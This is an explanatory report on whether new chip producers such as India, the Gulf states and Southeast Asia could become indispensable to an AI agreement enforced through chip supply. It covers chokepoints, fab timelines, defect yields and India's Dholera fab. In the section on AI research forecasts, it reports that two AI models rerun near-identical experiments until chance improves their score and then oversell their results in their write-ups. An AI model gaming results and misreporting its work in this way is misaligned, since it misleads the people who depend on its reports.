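# India, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia as new chip producers and possible members of an AI coalition

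## What makes a country hard to replace in the supply of AI chips?

AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make most of these chips, along with the memory they use and the machinery needed to produce them. India, the Gulf states, Malaysia and Vietnam are now spending money to enter the industry. The money goes to factories, shares in chip companies, and data centres full of chips made in other countries.

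Over the same years, researchers have proposed international agreements to limit, monitor or set conditions on advanced AI, and most of these proposals rely on the chip supply for enforcement. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains, began in December 2025 and has already admitted several of the newcomers. Whether an AI agreement would also need them depends largely on whether the rest of the world could make AI chips without them.

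### Why an AI agreement would rest on chips

Unlike a trained AI model, which is a file, a chip can't easily be copied. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), several properties make chips a good means for governments to control AI. Outsiders can detect large clusters of chips because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. A seller can refuse a buyer, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. Inspectors can count chips, and a handful of companies dominate several of the steps that produce them.

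*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on AI risk. Under it, the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training. Inspectors follow every new AI chip from the fab (the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) to a declared data centre, and a plant whose output they cannot follow has to stop making AI chips. Members can normally buy AI chips and outsiders normally cannot, so the supply of chips is both the reward for joining and the penalty for staying out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is also based on the expectation that states would sign to keep their access to chips. It identifies the United Arab Emirates and Saudi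 Arabia as two large importers that might resent the limits.

A coalition can control the supply of AI chips only if there are few production sites to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs needed to produce AI chips at fewer than 20. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six track chip production. They expect such tracking to hold up because, in the worst case, members could halt production at the few existing fabs, packaging plants and memory makers. The coalition therefore has to include any state that controls a step nobody else can perform, since that state can enforce the terms and, if it stays outside, can supply other non-members.

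Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between members are presumed approved, but each sale of chipmaking machinery needs the consensus of the agreement's executive council. They argue that a chip is useful for a few years while a fab produces chips for many years, and that a country might join, build up a supply chain and then leave. Under such a rule, a country with no AI chip industry when the agreement starts would have trouble acquiring one later.

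### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia, an American company, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a survey of how concentrated each layer of the industry is. Three companies supply 74% of the software that engineers use to lay out chips.

Nvidia owns no fabs, the factories that make chips. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and for AI chips the foundry is nearly always Taiwan's TSMC. The fab prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. Each generation of this process is called a node and is named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. AI chips are made at the leading edge, the newest nodes in volume production. These nodes require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them. Epoch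 AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, and that wafer fabrication ends roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

TSMC's rivals Samsung and Intel both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But bringing a device to market is far from matching TSMC's volume, and Samsung is still working on its yield, the fraction of chips on a wafer that work.

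The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Only three companies make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean and Micron is American, so South Korean companies hold over four fifths of the market and an American company holds the rest.

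Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory so closely that they work as one. TSMC's method, CoWoS, lays them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This happens about eight weeks before shipment. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this step at 90% in 2025, though it is already falling. In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed investors' estimates that TSMC's capacity would reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month during 2026 and that contract packagers would add another 50,000 to 60,000, which would give TSMC roughly 70% of the total. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that customers who could not get enough from TSMC have turned to other contractors, particularly SPIL and Amkor. SPIL is also Taiwanese, so Taiwan's share can fall less than TSMC's.

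The chips are then tested and assembled into servers. Scher and colleagues list both steps among those that inspectors should watch. Good market share data for these steps is scarce, partly because the main public trackers don't cover stages beyond the chip. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build many of the servers in plants across several countries, and no company at this stage has a monopoly like ASML's.

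The supply chain ends at the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though many of the buildings that house it are in other countries.

### A test for being hard to replace

High shares like these are not enough to create a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that one of them can stop the rest of the supply chain. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) gives the example of medical masks. In January 2020 China supplied about three quarters of the masks that the United States imported, and when it curbed exports, American stores ran out. Because masks are simple to make, American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production.

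A country is hard to replace when other suppliers could not make up for its loss within the period that matters. This depends on whether the country performs a step that AI chips need, what share of that step it holds, how much more the other suppliers could produce, and how long they or a new supplier would take to fill the rest of the gap.

The middle two questions combine into a short formula. Set the world's output of a step at 1 and let a country with share *s* drop out. Its rivals were producing 1 − *s*. If they can raise their output by a fraction *f*, they add *f*(1 − *s*), and the shortfall is

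*s* − *f*(1 − *s*).

If a supplier with 13% of world output drops out and its rivals can expand by *f* = 10%, they add 8.7% (10% of the remaining 87%), leaving about 4% of world output missing. If the supplier had 90%, its rivals would add only 1%, leaving 89% missing. To cover the loss completely, rivals would have to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 15% for the 13% supplier and 900% for the 90% supplier.

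The 10% is only an illustration. Nobody publishes *f*, and it changes with the market, so it helps to see how much the answer depends on it. The shares below are those of the suppliers above, plus Malaysia's 13% of the world's contract assembly and test.

| Supplier that drops out | Share of its step | Missing if rivals cannot expand | Missing if rivals add 10% | Missing if rivals add 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
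| Malaysia (contract assembly and test) | 13% | 13% | 4% | none |
| Micron (HBM) | 18% | 18% | 10% | none |
| Samsung (HBM) | 33% | 33% | 26% | none |
| SK Hynix (HBM) | 50% | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| Both South Korean companies (HBM) | 83% | 83% | 81% | 75% |
| TSMC (leading-edge wafers) | 90% | 90% | 89% | 85% |

Rivals' ability to replace lost supply hardly matters for the suppliers at the bottom, but it is the most important factor for those at the top. All three HBM makers are effectively sold out, so they could currently replace very little of each other's output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. While it lasts, *f* for HBM is close to zero, and even Micron's 18% would be very hard to replace. The best case for the newcomers is that a small supplier matters in a sold-out market, at least until the big ones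 finish their next plants.

The shortfall therefore has to be multiplied by the time it lasts. A gap of 4% for six months loses about eight days of world output. A gap of 89% for three years, a plausible guess given that a fab alone takes years to build, loses 32 months. Both figures overstate the loss because rivals would close the gap gradually. If they did so at a steady pace, each loss would be half as large, but the second would still be far larger than the first.

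The formula counts missing chips and leaves out prices. According to Akimitsu, this is reasonable when an input is a small share of the product's cost, because a rise in the input's price raises that cost only in proportion to its share. Gallium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so even doubling its price would barely make the chip more expensive, whereas having no gallium would stop production. HBM, by contrast, made up about two thirds of an AI chip's component cost by the end of 2025, so an HBM supplier can hurt its customers by raising prices long before it cuts off supply.

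### Which share to count

The formula is only as accurate as the share used in it, and the shares people quote often measure the wrong market. TSMC had 75% of all contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026). That is well below its 90% share of leading-edge wafers, because the wider market includes chips for cars, appliances and many other products. UMC has 4% and GlobalFoundries 3% in the same ranking, but neither makes leading-edge chips, so their share of AI chips is zero. Malaysia's 13% is also too broad a measure, since it covers the packaging and testing of all kinds of chips.

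The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest. If TSMC vanished, the 10% of leading-edge wafers that other companies make would nearly cover what AI chips consumed that year, provided that everybody else went without, but the switch would be slow because engineers design a chip around one foundry's process and have to rework it for another's. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is also moving to 3 nm, where AI will take up a larger part of capacity. In a shortage, AI chips could still take wafer capacity from less urgent customers, but they could gain almost no HBM or advanced packaging this way because AI already uses nearly all of both.

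### Who controls the plant

A country can pass all four questions and still have little say over what leaves its factories. *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026), a guide for officials who must rank economic dependencies, starts by asking who owns the companies at each step, who owns the intellectual property and on what terms, and where the tools come from. It adds that a map of bottlenecks does not show which ones matter most or how likely a state is to use them.

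South Korea has over 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it cannot fully decide where its HBM goes, because American export controls cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. Then a new round of controls effectively closed the Chinese market. A country with one new plant can expect to have much less say than South Korea over where its products go.

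A government can close a fab on its territory even if the fab runs on a foreign company's licensed process, with foreign machines and design software. This gives it real power if the fab's output would be hard to replace, but if other plants can take over the orders, closing it mostly hurts the host. The government also cannot easily redirect the output, expand it or keep the plant running against the wishes of the countries that service the machines. No country is entirely free of this kind of dependence. TSMC would be stuck without ASML, but ASML would also suffer without TSMC, and mutual dependence is much safer for a country than depending on a supplier that does not need it.

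### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) observed in *Weaponised interdependence* that global economic networks tend to grow a few hubs through which most traffic passes. Hubs attract more business because they are already busy, have lower costs, and gain experience faster by doing more. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The kind of AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would do both, by tracking new chips and denying them to outsiders.

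Farrell and Newman argue that a state with a hub also needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can give orders. They compared two networks in which the United States is central. In the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut off other countries. On the internet, the United States could collect information, but it had no institution with the power to make companies exclude another state. A new chip-producing country would likewise need export-control laws and officials who can apply them. Farrell and Newman also leave out markets where many suppliers sell an ordinary commodity, because these have no hub to seize. Routine chip assembly looks a lot like such a market.

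The theory has had critics from the start. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose older work on interdependence Farrell and Newman were answering, expected rival hubs to appear and lopsided networks to even out. Drezner argues in *The Dangers of Misunderstanding Economic Interdependence* that Washington exaggerates the threat that economic ties pose to national security. Lawfare's *Is No Network Safe From Weaponized Interdependence?*, a review of a later book on the theory, says the theory is useful but that it is still unclear when and how it applies.

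The best-supported objection is that countries adapt to economic pressure. Bromley and colleagues recount that after China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan built other supply chains and found substitutes within several years. Fishman makes the same point about American sanctions, arguing that each use gives other countries a reason to build alternatives that the United States does not control. He adds that the state applying the pressure must suffer much less than its target. A country with only a few chip plants would usually not meet that condition.

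The theory therefore probably holds for AI chips for some years and then weakens. Nobody will replace ASML's machines or South Korea's memory chips within months. But an AI agreement might have to last for decades, and it would give every state outside it a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues concede that China already has an emerging one.

### Five roles

It helps to separate five roles that a country can play in the supply of AI chips, sometimes several at once. News reports tend to describe any country with a large chip investment as a rising chip power, whichever of these roles it plays.

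A chokepoint supplier performs a step that others could not take over in time. The Netherlands is one because of ASML, Taiwan because of its fabs and packaging plants, and South Korea because of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An AI agreement that left out any of these countries would have a gap in its coverage from the start.

A replaceable supplier also does necessary work, but other suppliers could take over that work by expanding modestly. It may earn a great deal and employ many thousands of people. Its absence from an agreement would cause some delay and expense.

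An owner holds chips or shares in chip companies. A government's investment fund can own part of a chipmaker even if no wafers enter the country. The stake brings dividends, votes and perhaps a board seat, but export licences come from the governments of the countries where the company has its headquarters, plants and tool suppliers.

A host state is a country with AI data centres on its soil, whoever owns the chips in them. It can admit or refuse inspectors, cut the power or, in an extreme case, seize the chips. These powers matter a lot for monitoring how chips are used, but they give the host no control over the supply of new chips, and any chips it seized would be out of date within a few years.

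A transshipment point is a country that goods pass through on their way to somewhere else, in this case to evade export controls. It need not make, own or run any chips itself. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which about 3.4 million belong neither to China nor to any of the large owners that Epoch AI could identify. Smaller companies that are well known hold some of these, but the whereabouts of the rest are uncertain. An agreement would depend on customs officers in transit countries to stop the number of chips in uncertain locations from growing.

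## How soon would a new producer have to matter?

A fab that reaches full output in 2032 gives its country no leverage over an agreement signed in 2028, but it could matter a great deal if that agreement is still in force in 2040. The newcomers' prospects therefore depend on how soon AI advances and how quickly fabs can be built. During 2026 several forecasters greatly shortened their AI timelines. Fab construction has not sped up nearly as much, and in the United States it has slowed.

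### When very capable AI might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the shortest forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They mean that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

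Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of one estimate. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model run had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

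They then extrapolated in several ways. The trend in how well AI chooses promising research gives July or September 2027, the trend in how much researchers say AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, fitted to METR's figure, gives February 2027. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Other forecasters use different milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at roughly 50%. He has used that term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, a much lower bar than beating every expert. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects human-level ability across a broad range of mental work within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. John Schulman,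 a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI could surpass top experts at all work done on a computer in three to four years, which would be 2029 or 2030. 张 reported Schulman's view in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a podcast discussion in September.

Direct tests of AI doing research are less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a way of training AI. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both oversold the results in their write-ups.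 Newer models that had probably seen the human method did better but still could not match it.

This is a single task, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have. But other studies also find this weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to contrast open-ended research with the easily checked tasks on which agents now make progress.

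In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Even the lower estimate is high enough for a government to plan around.

These dates are uncertain because forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, and by November their group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters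 and AI experts had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had predicted slightly faster progress.

These forecasts don't give a date for an agreement, but they do suggest when governments would feel the most pressure to make one. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause now, followed by an international agreement. Their forecast dates assume that no such slowdown happens. An agreement that worked would delay very capable AI and would have to stay in force throughout the delay.

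### From decision to full output

A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Most of the rest pays for machines. The site needs steady ground, because vibration ruins the printing. A modern fab also needs about five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one needs as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021). These supplies have to be reliable. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, several fabs closed for weeks and Samsung alone lost over $270 million.

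Construction is the best-measured step. VerWey calculated the average time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, measures the time from permits and design to the handover of the building.

| Region | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 (VerWey) | Permits and design to handover (Exyte) |
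|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | no figure |
| South Korea | 20 months | no figure |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 19 months |
| Europe and the Middle East | 23 months | 34 months (Europe only) |
| China | 23 months | no figure |
| Americas | 24 months | 38 months (US only) |
| Southeast Asia | 26 months | 23 months (Singapore and Malaysia) |

Southeast Asia ranks last in VerWey's column, which averages the whole region over thirty years, and second in Exyte's, which is recent and covers only the region's two most experienced countries. For very large fabs, VerWey found Southeast Asia about level with Taiwan, though from only four projects in each. Exyte's 19 months for Taiwan may understate the usual build time there, since TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025) traces the figure to a single large fab. India has no row because it has built too few fabs to average.

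Experience seems to make building fabs much faster. China cut its average construction time from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while it built 95 fabs. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, as the number of projects fell from 55 to 22. VerWey blames permits for part of the increase. Exyte's engineers also point out that Taiwanese builders work around the clock and know the job well enough to need fewer detailed drawings.

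The fab then needs tools. A typical large fab holds about 2,000, each with around 50 connections for power, gases, water and so on. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines each travel in 40 freight containers. Mature-node fabs don't need those, but they do need etching, deposition and inspection tools, which many other buyers also want. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports an industry association's count of nearly 89 fabs that companies are planning or building for 2026–2030. In September, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) listed equipment shortages among the things that could slow expansion. A first-time buyer with one small fab is unlikely to be served first.

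A newcomer then needs a manufacturing process to run on those tools. It normally licenses a process of hundreds of steps from an established chipmaker. Identical machines behave slightly differently in a new building, so engineers adjust each step until the wafers match those from the original fab. Much of the knowledge is in the engineers' heads. SemiAnalysis found that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan. This is one reason its foreign fabs depend on staff sent from there.

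TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows how long a new fab takes under good conditions. TSMC had enough money and used a 4 nm process that it already ran in Taiwan. It announced the fab in 2020 and started volume production at the end of 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes the fab as still ramping up in July 2026, with tools due to enter the second fab that autumn and the third in September 2027. Intel and Samsung also fell behind their first targets for new American fabs, according to TrendForce.

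Test wafers come next. A wafer typically spends two or three months passing through a fab, so engineers who change an early step may wait that long for the final result. Even in Taiwan, TSMC allows many months for this stage. It plans to finish the first building of its 1.4 nm fab in April 2027, begin trial production there and reach volume production in 2028, according to the Korean news story *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축* (권, 2026).

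Customers then have to approve the chips. Under the car industry's AEC-Q100 standard, for example, a chipmaker runs samples from three production lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The customer then tests the chip in its own product. A carmaker may spend a year or more on this and has little reason to hurry if its current supplier is reliable.

A newcomer would need roughly a year for finance, permits and design, two years to build, up to a year for tools and test wafers, and one or two more for approvals and reaching full output. A government that decided today would have a mature-node fab running at full output in 2031 or 2032 if little went wrong. Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) cites a veteran analyst who expects Elon Musk's proposed chip complex in Texas, a richer and more ambitious project, to take five to ten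 years to materialise. The newcomer's timeline is close to the lower end of that range.

Packaging plants are simpler than fabs, but new ones for AI chips still take years. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) lists six new packaging and substrate plants, all from experienced companies such as Micron, Amkor and Samsung. Three have a target date of 2029, and SK Hynix's plant has slipped by a year. Voltgrid News is a small outlet, but the dates are plausible. India's first large commercial fab, at Dholera, is already behind its original schedule.

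### Why new fabs start with small chips

Tiny specks and flaws land on every wafer, and a single one in the wrong place can kill a chip. Suppose they fall at random, with *D* defects per square centimetre. A chip of area *A* then has *A* × *D* defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*).

Over many chips, this chance is the fab's yield. In a young fab with *D* = 0.5, a controller of 0.1 square centimetres, the kind of chip that runs a washing machine, has 0.05 defects on average and a yield of about 95%. An AI processor of 8 square centimetres has four defects on average and a yield of about 2%. Nvidia's H100 processor is close to this size, at about 8.14 square centimetres according to *Sangam* (2025), and a standard printing machine can't expose much more than that at once.

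A mature process has far fewer defects. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) uses 0.1 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 5 nm process. The number of working chips from one 300 mm wafer, the standard size for modern fabs, is then roughly as follows.

| | Controller (0.1 cm²) | AI processor (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that fit on the wafer | 6,900 | 65 |
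| Working chips at *D* = 0.5 | 6,500 | 1 |
| Working chips at *D* = 0.1 | 6,800 | 29 |

The cleaner process increases the output of controllers by only about 4%, but it multiplies the output of AI processors by about 25. For half its chips to work, a fab making the processor needs *D* below 0.09, while a fab making the controller can have a *D* of almost 7.

The formula underestimates the yield of large chips because defects tend to cluster, leaving some chips with several and others with none. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore prefers a formula that allows for clustering, *Y* = (1 + *AD*/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means tighter clusters. With α = 3, an illustrative value, the processor's yield at *D* = 0.5 rises from 2% to 8%. Designers also include spare cores and switch off defective ones, which makes many more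 chips usable. Clustering and spare cores make little difference to the controller, whose yield is already high.

A new fab that makes small chips therefore has something to sell within months, and the income pays for the slow work of tracing defects. A fab that began with AI processors would scrap nearly everything while it learned. It would also need leading-edge tools, a far more complicated process and a customer willing to risk an expensive design on an untried factory. The newcomers' choice of mature nodes makes business sense, but their first fabs do not add to the supply of AI chips.

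### How earlier newcomers fared

Taiwan's chip industry began in 1976, when a government institute licensed an outdated process from the American company RCA. TSMC followed in 1987 with technology and money from the Dutch company Philips. It started about two generations behind the leaders, roughly caught up around 2000, about 25 years after the RCA licence, and took the lead only in the late 2010s.

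South Korea was faster in memory chips. Samsung bought a small chip company in 1974, committed itself to memory in 1983 with a design from Micron, and was the world's largest memory maker by the early 1990s. Memory suited a well-funded latecomer because the product is standard and customers can switch suppliers easily. Samsung also survived years of heavy losses, which few companies could have done.

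China has tried hardest and longest to catch up in chipmaking. A state project launched in 1990 took about seven years to get a fab running, and by then its process was obsolete. SMIC, now China's leading foundry, opened in 2000, reached 14 nm in 2019 and had a 7 nm-class process in 2022, about four years after TSMC. It did this without extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government does not let ASML sell to China. In September, DIGITIMES reported that Chinese researchers had outlined a route below 3 nm with older machines, which is still far from having a working fab.

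VerWey counts 184 fabs built on new sites in China in those thirty years and 84 in Taiwan. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of the large, advanced fabs in China. So a country can have many modern fabs and still depend on other countries' companies for the newest processes.

These three succeeded, but many others failed. India's state-owned Semiconductor Complex began production in 1984, lost its fab to a fire in 1989 and never caught up. Communicant, a German venture with backing from Intel and Dubai, abandoned a half-built fab in 2003. Hongxin, in the Chinese city of Wuhan, promised 14 nm and then 7 nm chips and collapsed around 2020 without selling any. Abu Dhabi announced a fab and never built it. Established companies drop out too, as GlobalFoundries did in 2018 when it stopped work on its 7 nm process, mostly because of the cost.

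Rapidus is the best evidence that a new producer could move faster. Japanese companies and their government set it up in 2022 to make 2 nm chips with a process from IBM. It made its first test transistors in July 2025, though these are weak evidence about yield, and has aimed for mass production in 2027. If it achieves good yields by then, it will have taken five years. But Japan already had experienced engineers and some of the world's best suppliers of tools and materials. For a country that starts with neither, twenty years is a fair central guess for leading-edge logic, and ten would be very fast.

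### Three periods

It makes sense to divide the future at the end of 2028 and again at the end of 2035.

Only plants already under construction can matter by the end of 2028. Some of the newcomers' fabs and packaging plants will open by then, but few will run at full capacity and none will make leading-edge processors, so the countries that are hard to replace in the chip supply chain will be the same as today.

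Between 2029 and 2035, a newcomer has time to finish a first fab, bring it to full capacity and perhaps start a second. Judging by past entrants, it won't reach the leading edge alone. A foreign company could bring a more advanced production step, most plausibly packaging, and the country's importance would then depend on how much of the world's capacity for that step the company put there.

A country that started in the early 2020s could be approaching the leading edge after 2035 if it matched Taiwan's or China's pace rather than giving up, which is more common.

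The argument for focusing on the period up to 2028 is that the decisive choices may be made then. If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right, governments that want to limit AI have a year or two to agree, so they will have to work with the existing supply chain rather than wait for India or Malaysia to become important. An agreement signed in that period could also keep the industry's structure as it is if it restricted sales of chipmaking machines, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would.

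The later periods could matter because states might need to keep limits on AI for decades after signing an agreement, and a country left outside it would have all that time to build fabs. Governments may also take longer to agree, particularly if Erdil's forecast of 2040 is closer to the truth. New producers may also need less time than the historical durations suggest, because AI that can do the work of top engineers could shorten process transfer and yield improvement, which consist largely of finding faults in data. It would do less to shorten construction, the months a wafer spends in the fab or the wait for ASML's machines.

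The period up to 2028 should matter most in deciding who must sign at the outset. Even a one-in-five chance of such powerful AI before 2029 is a strong reason to negotiate early, and no plausible speed-up would make a newcomer a chokepoint by then. The later periods matter more for the rules on chipmaking machines. A government that expects such rules has a reason to order machines before it signs, and the countries that make the machines have a reason to settle the rules before those orders ship.

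## What will India's Dholera fab make, and when?

India's hopes of mass-producing chips depend mainly on one fab under construction at Dholera, near the coast of Gujarat in western India. Tata Electronics, part of the Tata conglomerate, is building the fab, the country's first large commercial one, with technology from Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), a Taiwanese foundry. Commercial production is now due in mid-2028 and will probably start mostly at 90 nm, a node that the leading chipmakers introduced around 2004.

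### Earlier attempts

The fire of 1989 destroyed the state-owned Semiconductor Complex's fab in Mohali, in the northern state of Punjab. The government rebuilt the plant, now called the Semi-Conductor Laboratory, and it makes small batches of 180 nm chips, largely for India's space programme. In the 2010s the government provisionally approved commercial fabs proposed by two private groups, one of which had IBM as a partner, but neither group built one.

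A new subsidy scheme drew three more applicants in early 2022. According to SemiAnalysis, one was ISMC, an investment group that wanted to build a 65 nm fab for about $3 billion. The Israeli chipmaker Tower would have supplied the process and taken half of the fab's capacity, giving it a customer from its first day. But Intel had just agreed to buy Tower, and ISMC's project stalled while that purchase was delayed and then cancelled. The mining company Vedanta and the iPhone assembler Foxconn applied together and announced an investment of $19.5 billion, but neither had a process for making advanced chips, and they never secured one from a company that did. Foxconn withdrew in July 2023.

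Unlike Vedanta, Tata has a signed licence for processes that already work in another fab. It doesn't have the purchase commitment that ISMC had, because PSMC has not publicly promised to buy any of the output.

### Who pays for it

Tata Group (2024) announced the Indian government's approval of the Dholera fab on 29 February 2024. The fab would cost up to ₹910 billion (about $11 billion) and process up to 50,000 wafers per month. Its products would include power-management chips, display drivers and microcontrollers, the small processors that run appliances and car parts.

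The central government pays 50% of what it counts as the fab's eligible cost. Under Gujarat State Electronics Mission's *Gujarat Semiconductor Policy*, the state adds 40% of the central government's contribution, or another 20% of eligible cost. TrendForce's *PSMC’s Frank Huang Explores Global Expansion through Fab IP* (2024) reports PSMC's chairman, Frank Huang, as saying that Indian taxpayers will cover 70% of the investment and Tata 30%, but that split applies only to the eligible cost, which is part of the total.

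The contract for the central government's share, signed on 5 March 2025, is for about ₹340 billion, according to the legal publisher SCC Online. If that is half of the eligible cost, the eligible cost is about ₹680 billion, or three quarters of the headline ₹910 billion, and Gujarat's share would be about ₹136 billion. The two governments would then pay ₹476 billion, or 52% of the headline figure, and Tata would have to find the other ₹434 billion. In October 2024 Huang spoke of $7–8 billion in subsidies, according to Chen and Hsiao's *PSMC chairman turns caution towards India to optimism amid Tata partnership*. He seems to have applied the 70% subsidy rate to the whole $11 billion, whereas the contract implies subsidies closer to $6 billion.

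The central government pays its share alongside Tata's as construction proceeds, so it shares the risk that the project fails halfway. Once the fab is open, Tata bears most of the risk, although Gujarat subsidises electricity for ten years, sells water cheaply and will pay half the cost of a desalination plant.

### What ministers promised and what happened

At the foundation ceremony on 13 March 2024, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the Dholera fab's first chip would be out in December 2026. He said the fab would make chips at 28, 50 and 55 nm and expected India to be among the world's top five chip ecosystems by 2029, according to The Pioneer's *First chip from Tata's Dholera plant will be out in December 2026* (2024). Huang gave the same date that month and said that the fab would make 28 nm chips, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Tata-PSMC wafer fab to produce first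 Indian chip by 2026*. Expectations had grown by early 2025, when Chen wrote in *When chips are down, India chips in* that the fab would reach its full 50,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026.

These dates never fitted the timing of the project's agreements. Tata and PSMC completed their technology agreement only in September 2024, six months after Vaishnaw's promise, and Tata did not have a contract for its central government subsidy until March 2025. That left 21 months until December 2026, the average time in Taiwan from the start of construction to production.

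In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Dholera would rely mainly on 90 nm at first, and Vaishnaw moved the start of commercial production to mid-2028, 18 months after the date he had given for the first chip. TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) also relays a Tata spokesperson's reply that the company had always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later, and that 28 nm would still be a key part of what it offers.

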